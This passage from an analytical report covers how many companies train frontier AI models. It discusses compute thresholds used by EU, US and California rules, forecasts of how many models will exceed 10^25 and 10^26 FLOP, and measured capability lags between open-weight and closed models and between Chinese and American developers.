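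A developer can also leave the frontier temporarily. Google led both indexes in February 2026, but by September its best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google had still not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June. The tenth-place model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had passed on March 5. Google was then almost exactly six months behind, and a count taken a week or two later might have left it out. It was back near the top in October and November.

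New companies can arrive just as quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. Z.ai was the first to join Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by xAI, Meta and Moonshot. Google wasn't among the six. A fixed score, like a fixed compute threshold, lets in more companies over time, but the followers had also moved closer to the leader. Moonshot entered in third place with 57 points, when the leader had 60.

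The newcomers have little in common. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies. Thinking Machines is a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Z.ai is new to the top of the rankings, but it had already done a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP under its old name, Zhipu. Moonshot is probably the strongest counterexample to the idea that only the richest firms can compete. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* described it as matching Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

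### Few closed providers, many open ones

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, counted four substantive providers of closed models in February and far more providers of open-weight ones (Lambert, 2026). He did not list the four, though he named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three American labs.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on September 1 were closed and the next four were open or due to become open.

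Use of open models is much more concentrated than their supply. Lambert called adoption "brutally concentrated", with only the most successful models getting any, and expected many small and mid-sized builders to move into niches or change their business. The leading group is also small. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight releases from eight developers since 2023. Its four entries for 2026 come from two of them, Z.ai and Moonshot. Meta and Mistral, which released every model listed for 2023, have no entries after 2024.

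Lambert's prediction of a shake-out may still come true, but several large companies have released open-weight models since February. Meta returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines released Inkling in July, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. For a regulator, the few open developers near the frontier matter more than the rest, because nobody can recall their models after release. By Raschka's measure, there were at least two in early December, Moonshot and Amazon.

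### Whom governments treat as frontier developers

The White House works with a list of six companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The task force's deadlines implement a voluntary accord from September 2026.

Since SpaceX owns xAI, these six are all the American developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list except Inflection. They make a good list of American companies that have trained very large models. The list fits the six-month test less well, because it includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, and leaves out Amazon and Moonshot. Amazon's absence is easy to understand, since it released Ergo's weights two months after the accord. Moonshot is Chinese, so an American agreement was unlikely to include it.

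The EU's equivalent is a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not they sign. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. About two dozen companies were on the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025, but many were small firms with no model anywhere near the threshold, so the length of the list is a poor guide to the number of frontier developers. Of the twelve developers with a model above 10^25, five had signed the safety chapter: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. xAI signed only that chapter. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused and no Chinese company signed.

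Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (through SpaceX) appear on both governments' lists.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that ownership of AI chips is concentrated, but not so much that a few companies own nearly all of them. If they did, the number of frontier developers could hardly grow. The paper estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

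Google owned about a quarter of the world's capacity and Meta about a tenth, but both used much of theirs for other things, such as serving cloud customers and recommending posts and ads. Together, the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half. Epoch AI calls these figures tentative, and it knows least about Google and Meta.

Developers with more computing capacity don't always rank higher. Google fell to tenth place while it owned more AI chips than any other company. xAI, which had the largest known training run, agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic.

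The leaders' share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the total and keep growing that much faster than the total would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. This is not a forecast, and the two companies would have to keep finding money at an extraordinary rate.

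Computing power differs more between countries than between companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If China's share was the same at the end of 2025, its companies had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at home, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone used. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had to share that computing power with the rest of the country, although companies can also rent chips abroad.

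Even so, a run at the EU's threshold needs very little of this capacity. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 3,200 of them would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. That is 0.02% of the chips running at the end of 2025, so a chip shortage will not keep the number of developers above 10^25 small. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 160,000 chips for 90 days. That is 1% of the world's total, or about a quarter of what xAI had. Far fewer companies could set that many aside for one model.

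## How many models will cross the thresholds by 2028 and 2030?

In spring 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI forecast that same spring that about 235 models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2030 if past trends continued. By late 2026, the total above 10^25 was probably on course for the lower half of the forecast range. The total above 10^26 seemed well below Epoch AI's projected path, although developers disclose too little for outsiders to be sure.

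### How a fixed threshold fills up

Both forecasts use the same arithmetic, which this made-up example shows. Suppose developers release 40 notable models every year and the largest training run grows fivefold a year. Each year, four of the 40 models use more than a fifth as much compute as that year's largest run. Six use between a twenty-fifth and a fifth as much, and there are eight, ten and twelve models in the next three bands down, each of which spans another factor of five. In the first year, the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

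| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Running total | New models above a fifth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 18 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^28 | 28 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 40 | 100 | 4 |

In the first year, only the top band is above 10^26. Every band moves up by a factor of five each year, so one more band clears the threshold each time until all 40 new models do. The number of models released above the threshold each year rises tenfold, even though the industry releases no more models than before and may have the same developers. After the fifth year, the cumulative total grows by 40 a year unless the industry expands.

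The relative threshold in the last column rises as fast as the models' training compute, so four models a year will cross it indefinitely. Older models also drop below it as it rises. Both forecasts define the group near the frontier as models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A record-setting model would fall below that threshold about 17 months after setting the record.

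Slower growth would only delay the filling. If the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would reach the size in the bottom row in year 8.

### Dividing up a compute budget

Kumar and Manning project the total compute developers will use for training each year, divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and count the models above each threshold. For example, if developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year, and models of around 10^27 FLOP usually account for half of it, that is enough for about five of them. If models of around 10^26 FLOP account for another fifth, that is enough for 20.

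Because the budget and the split are both uncertain, Kumar and Manning run the calculation many times with different values and report the range that contains 90% of the results. Their historical data end in 2023, so they also had to predict 2024.

| Threshold | Median, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

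The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 above a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. The number stays nearly constant because the forecast assumes that the spread of models below the largest one will stay about the same. It would change if leading developers got further ahead of the rest, or if more companies joined them.

Such a rule would have covered only five of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The largest run on the list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25.

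### Six inputs and three scenarios

Epoch AI's forecast starts instead with the largest training run of each year. The size of that run depends on the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. At the start of 2025 the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If they run for 100 days at 40% of each chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, a little less than the estimate for Grok-3.

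Each year in the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster roughly triples, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing speed, and training runs get 13% longer. Together, these changes make training compute grow about 4.6-fold. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, and much less from cheaper computing.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest. Epoch AI uses them to estimate the sizes of the models below the largest one. It takes the distribution from 2010 to 2024, reshapes it to fit the assumed number of models close to the largest in size, randomly draws each year's models from it, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

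| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending, perhaps because progress disappoints. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors fund many developers at once because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

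In the first years, the spread in the forecast depends mostly on how many models come close to the largest run, because 10^26 is still near the frontier and few other models can reach it. By 2030 this hardly matters, because the frontier will be far above 10^26. The total then depends on how many models developers release altogether and how far the smaller ones trail the largest. The shape of the distribution is a weak point, since using the pattern of 2010 instead of 2017 can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less, and chip efficiency and run length make little difference.

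Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power all this training. An early version of its forecast needed too much electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI cut the median cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The final median scenario still needs around 50 gigawatts for training, about half the capacity it expected all AI data centers to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

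When Epoch AI tested a simpler version of the method on data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four high thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. That is decent for a field that changed so much in between, but an error of five is large when the true number is ten.

Both forecasts show the number of models above 10^26 rising, but Epoch AI's median reaches 80 at the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's reaches 81. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data, because both rely mainly on Epoch AI's database of notable models. They also differ on how many models are near the largest run. Epoch AI's median trend implies six or seven in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

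Both could understate what a regulator would face, because a law applies to a model whether or not it is notable. Epoch AI warned of the fourfold undercount for models far below the frontier, but it could apply at 10^26 by about 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study, projects that the largest models of that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A 10^26 run would then use about one five-thousandth of the compute of the largest run, the same fraction as a 10^23 run in mid-2025.

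### The forecasts in late 2026

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the 10^25 threshold is holding up reasonably well. If developers keep adding two models a month to the estimated 67 in November 2026, the total will be about 117 at the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching the median forecast of 165 would take about four new models a month. Kumar and Manning expect the pace to rise, but no public count shows whether it has.

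Models are passing the higher threshold more slowly than Epoch AI expected. Its median forecast was ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and 30 a year later. Only two, Grok-3 and Grok 4, have a current public estimate above 10^26. The forecast of 30 looks reasonable for its time, given how quickly models passed the lower threshold. GPT-4 passed 10^25 in March 2023, and 33 models had done so 27 months later. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, so the same pace would bring the total to 33 by about May 2027.

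Anthropic has since given a reason to doubt that pace. In December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, noted that the figure includes post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

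A generous guess at the true total might include the two Grok models, three from Anthropic, and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. That makes 11, about what the conservative scenario predicted for the start of 2027. The guess could be off by several models, but it would have to be badly wrong for the total to reach 30.

Lack of money doesn't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, at least as fast as the growth the median scenario assumed for the largest cluster. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would now be around 7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 14 times the estimate for Grok 4. Either a developer has not disclosed a very large run, or the leaders have used most of their new compute for other work, such as serving customers, running experiments and training more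 models of moderate size. The second explanation fits Anthropic's disclosure better.

The supply of chips may also hold back growth toward 2030. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The median scenario requires the largest cluster to grow almost fourfold a year, so its share of the world's chips would keep rising. This can continue for a while because the best-equipped developers together probably use less than half of the total. Epoch AI expects that once they use most of it, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

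Kumar and Manning's range for 10^26 is still within reach. Starting from 11 models at the end of 2026, developers would need to add 34 in two years to reach the range's lower end of 45. That is about 1.4 a month, slower than the rate at which models were passing 10^25 in 2024.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic's statement is unusually informative, but Anthropic said only "most" and didn't name the models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes on the same forum, guessed that Claude Fable 5 and probably Claude Opus 5.5 were above 10^26 operations and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below. Nesov had earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he considered a figure four times lower, which would move the models from well above the American threshold to below it.

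Epoch AI's forecast is also hard to test because it covers only notable, public models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. As developers publish less, fewer models qualify, so the recorded total can fall short of the forecast even if the forecast was right about how many models exist. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had fallen slightly since 2021, and it thought most of the drop came from missing data.

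Models that stay inside a company never enter the record. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that OpenAI had published a similar chart with an unreleased model from November. The charts show pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text. Pretraining loss is useful for comparing a company's successive models, but it doesn't show how many operations were used to train them, because both better methods and more compute can lower it.

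The choice of which operations to count adds to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data.

Heavier post-training could also increase the number of legally separate models. Epoch AI cites EU guidelines under which a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modifications that large were once rare. If they become common, the EU's count will grow faster than Epoch AI's forecast, which covers only new training runs.

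When the California Department of Technology advises the legislature on the state's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. A relative threshold would be harder for them to verify, because they would need to know the size of the largest training run anywhere. If Grok 4 is the largest, a threshold at one tenth of its size is 5 × 10^25, and OpenAI's GPT-5, estimated at 6.6 × 10^25, is above it. If someone has secretly done a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold is 5 × 10^26, and GPT-5 is far below it.

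### More models without more developers

Neither forecast covers how many companies will train these models. In mid-2025, developers had an average of 2.75 models above 10^25 FLOP. At that average, Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models would mean 60 developers. But 17 developers, the upper estimate for today, could reach the same total with an average of just under ten models each, and OpenAI already had eight in mid-2025.

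The second outcome doesn't require newcomers, because a run at a fixed threshold becomes an ever smaller project for the leaders. A newcomer benefits only from the falling price of the run. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, as Epoch AI assumes, the hardware cost of a given run falls by a little under three quarters in five years, while the cost of the largest cluster in the median scenario rises more than sixtyfold. Most of the models above a fixed threshold can therefore come from companies that were there from the start.

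The number of developers could still grow quickly if investors spread their money more widely, as in the aggressive scenario, or if companies outside the leading group used more of their chips for training. Epoch AI named a forecast of their number as a priority for future work.

Under California's law, the number of short reports on new models would grow with the number of models, but a regulator overseeing 165 models from 17 companies would have at most 17 safety frameworks to read.

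## How many months behind the leaders are the followers?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model that the public could use. Other estimates from 2026 range from just over one month to ten months. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but most of it comes from how people measure the gap.

Nearly all the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese developers with American ones. A closed American developer can be a follower too, as Google was in September.

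### Lag and score gap

Written as formulas, the two measures are:

score gap = leader's best score today − follower's best score today

lag = today − first day a leader had at least the follower's score of today

Raschka's lags of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo come from the Progress Index, a general capability score from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The 93 days are counted from September 1, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337. Ergo had 323 points, the same as Claude Fable 5 from June.

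When the leaders improve faster, the same lag in months corresponds to a larger gap in capability, so the two measures don't have to move together. On these figures, the best public score rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and by roughly 31 points in the next 93 days.

Between releases, the lag grows by one day every day. It was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 a month later because no better open-weight model had appeared. An average over launch days will therefore be shorter than an average over all days. The lag at launch drops from 64 to 52 days if it is counted to October 23, when Moonshot introduced the model but nobody could download it yet.

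### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Neither measure is much use without a score that stays comparable over the years. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method the ECI uses to avoid this problem.

The method comes from the scoring of exams. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score of a model is:

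1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

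Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take humans. If that still holds, a leader with an 8-point advantage can handle tasks about three times as long as a follower can. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and even old models' scores can change when new results are added.

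The Progress Index is the same kind of estimate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, but uses only the company's own evaluations.

### Three, four or six months

In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best scores of closed and open-weight models over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. It found that from January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points.

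The lag varied a lot in that period. By Epoch AI's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at launch. Much of this disagreement arises because Epoch AI treats two models as level if the difference between their scores is not statistically significant, as with Llama's 128 points and Claude's 130.

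Seven months later, Epoch AI repeated the measurement with a different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI tests for significance with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then refits the whole index and checks which of the two models scores higher. It repeats this many times. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up.

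This test favors followers, since a model can score lower than the leader in 94 of 100 samples and still count as having caught up. Noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The two rules can give different lags for Kimi K2.6, the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's May table. Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out on November 18, 2025. Under the strict rule, its lag on release day is therefore 153 days. If the 5% rule also counts it as matching Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models from December, the lag falls to about 75 days, because the next closed models to take the lead came out on February 5.

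The strict rule is almost the same as Raschka's and fits the score gap better. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, leaders take almost seven months to gain 8 points. Six months is therefore probably the better summary of early 2026. Four months is a lower estimate for anyone who wants to be sure the leader is ahead.

### Public and private tests

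Most of the benchmarks used for these figures are public, so developers can study the questions and train for them. Followers lag further on private tests, whose questions stay secret. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The comparison measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same score. The scores are usually five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of them on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on January 20, 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison includes about 110 such measurements.

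The figure for private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped a closed model reach a given score sooner. But the difference between the public and private figures is large. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates may understate the lag because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

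The obvious explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, because they want to appear right behind. He also points to WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. Still, he thinks the Chinese models are genuinely strong and considers it naive to attribute their results to overfitting.

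The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, including two with questions that developers could not have trained on. The ECI gives much the same lag for that model, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to GPT-5's score eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5. CAISI's finding therefore doesn't specifically support the private-test figure. Epoch AI's average is shorter mainly because it follows the best open-weight model from any developer, which that spring was Kimi K2.6, while CAISI measured only DeepSeek's lag.

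### Should old and new benchmarks share one scale?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to measuring all models on a single set of tests. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their own time, and they stop caring about it once models improve enough to saturate it. They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras and pick about four benchmarks for each. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100, score the other models relative to it and average each model's scores.

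| Era | Early closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 months, counting from ChatGPT's launch |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. The argument about aging benchmarks is good, but the case for the halving is weaker, because it depends on three eras whose boundaries they drew afterward, and because followers began the second era 12 points behind instead of 36.

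The table is also a narrower measure than the lag, because it shows only how long followers took to match a model from the start of an era. Leaders release newer models in the meantime. By the time DeepSeek matched o1 in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3.

### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and several people measured it within weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Until then, policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

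The most detailed reply was *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). It identified the closed models just above and just below Kimi K3 and used their release dates as the ends of a range. It also fitted smooth trend lines to the American and Chinese records, which gave a second estimate that depends less on when each company happened to release a model.

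| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks for the agentic era | None; ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, neighboring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Same index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Progress Index, at release of the weights | 3.1 months |
| ECI, neighboring models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The choice of tests explains most of the spread. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was strongest at coding. It was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, which counts toward the ECI. Moonshot's own announcement covered 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested serious mathematics or long documents. Even so, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

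The ECI figure was preliminary, and scaling01 calculated it partly from results Moonshot had published. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, the top of that interval matches a closed model from late April and the bottom matches one from the previous December. Uncertainty about this one score therefore means the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

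People who used Kimi K3 mostly favored the longer estimates. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

### Looking forward, and the models nobody can see

All the lags so far are measured backward, from the follower's current model to an older one of the same level. A regulator worried about a new closed model wants to know instead how long it will be before anyone can download a model that strong.

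The answers can differ a lot because progress comes in discrete releases. By Raschka's figures, the first open-weight model to match Claude Fable 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. On the day of Kimi's release, the backward-looking lag was 64 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 and matched a newer model. A forecast made in June from a 64-day lag would have put the match in August.

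Counting the leaders' unreleased models makes the lag longer still. On April 7, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model of the same class as Fable 5. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had been using a version of it since February 24. If that version was already as capable as Fable 5, which is uncertain, then Anthropic had this level of capability 253 days, or more than eight months, before the public could download a model that matched it.

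Followers also spend time testing and preparing their models, so only the difference between the two delays counts:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Nobody publishes all of these numbers. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4 and, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, about 114 days for Fable 5, so long delays are not new. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add a month to the lag. A leader that holds back its best model for commercial or legal reasons could add much more, and to outsiders the followers would just seem to be catching up.

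In July 2026, scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. Extending the trend of all Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, while extending Moonshot's own steeper trend gave late December 2026. Both dates now look a little too late. Fable 5's ECI score was within about a point of scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached that level by early November, seven months after the announcement. The seven-month figure mixes two indexes and relies on an estimated score, so it could be off by a month or two.

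### Is the lag shrinking?

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, forecast that the lag would disappear around December 3, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been falling steadily since the summer of 2024, and extended a straight line through the data to zero.

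Dborin doubted it. Repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks from the same company gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend line. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. Dborin concluded that the answer depends on how you measure, and that parity by Christmas and a permanent five-month lag were both defensible readings.

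On December 3, the lag was 93 days. Raschka used the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, but the forecast was wrong by both measures. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the old version of the Intelligence Index and 12 points behind on the new one.

The extrapolation relied on two weak assumptions: that progress in coding represented progress in general, and that the leaders would keep improving at their old pace relative to the followers. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

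Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Raschka's lags at the release of the weights show no clear direction:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, but the change of method makes the increase hard to interpret, and four months is well within the margin of error of the earlier figure. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never cross on the ECI.

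The lag has clearly shrunk in coding. For general capability, the evidence fits a lag that has risen and fallen since 2024 without a lasting trend. It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is the start of such a trend.

A steady lag in months can still mean a widening gap in capability if the leaders are improving faster. The top ECI score rose from about 157 in February 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of around 23 points a year, up from 14 earlier. A four-month lag used to equal a little under 5 points and now equals almost 8.

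### China and the United States

The lag between Chinese and American developers is a separate quantity, although people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that set a new high on the ECI in that time was American. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

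That average is about twice Epoch AI's open-to-closed lag for 2023 to 2025, for two reasons. First, it uses a stricter rule, which counts a Chinese model as caught up only if it comes within one ECI point of an American one. Second, the best open-weight models were American for part of the period. Llama 3.1 405B shortened the open-to-closed lag in 2024, but not the lag between China and the United States.

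The two lags have since become nearly the same, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. In early December 2026 they were equal, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one in Raschka's comparison. American open-weight models were about three months further back. If Moonshot stopped publishing Kimi's weights, the open-to-closed lag would roughly double, but the lag between the countries would not change.

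The averages also don't show how the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber tasks.

### From the data center to a gaming card

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. Even compressed to about half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of almost 50 top gaming graphics cards.

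In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for frontier performance to become available on a single card of that kind, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500. Epoch AI calculated that the card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed model of about 40 billion parameters, with room left for the text the model is working on and for other software. It then compared the trend for open-weight models below that size with the trend for the best public models of any size.

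| Test | Average lag |
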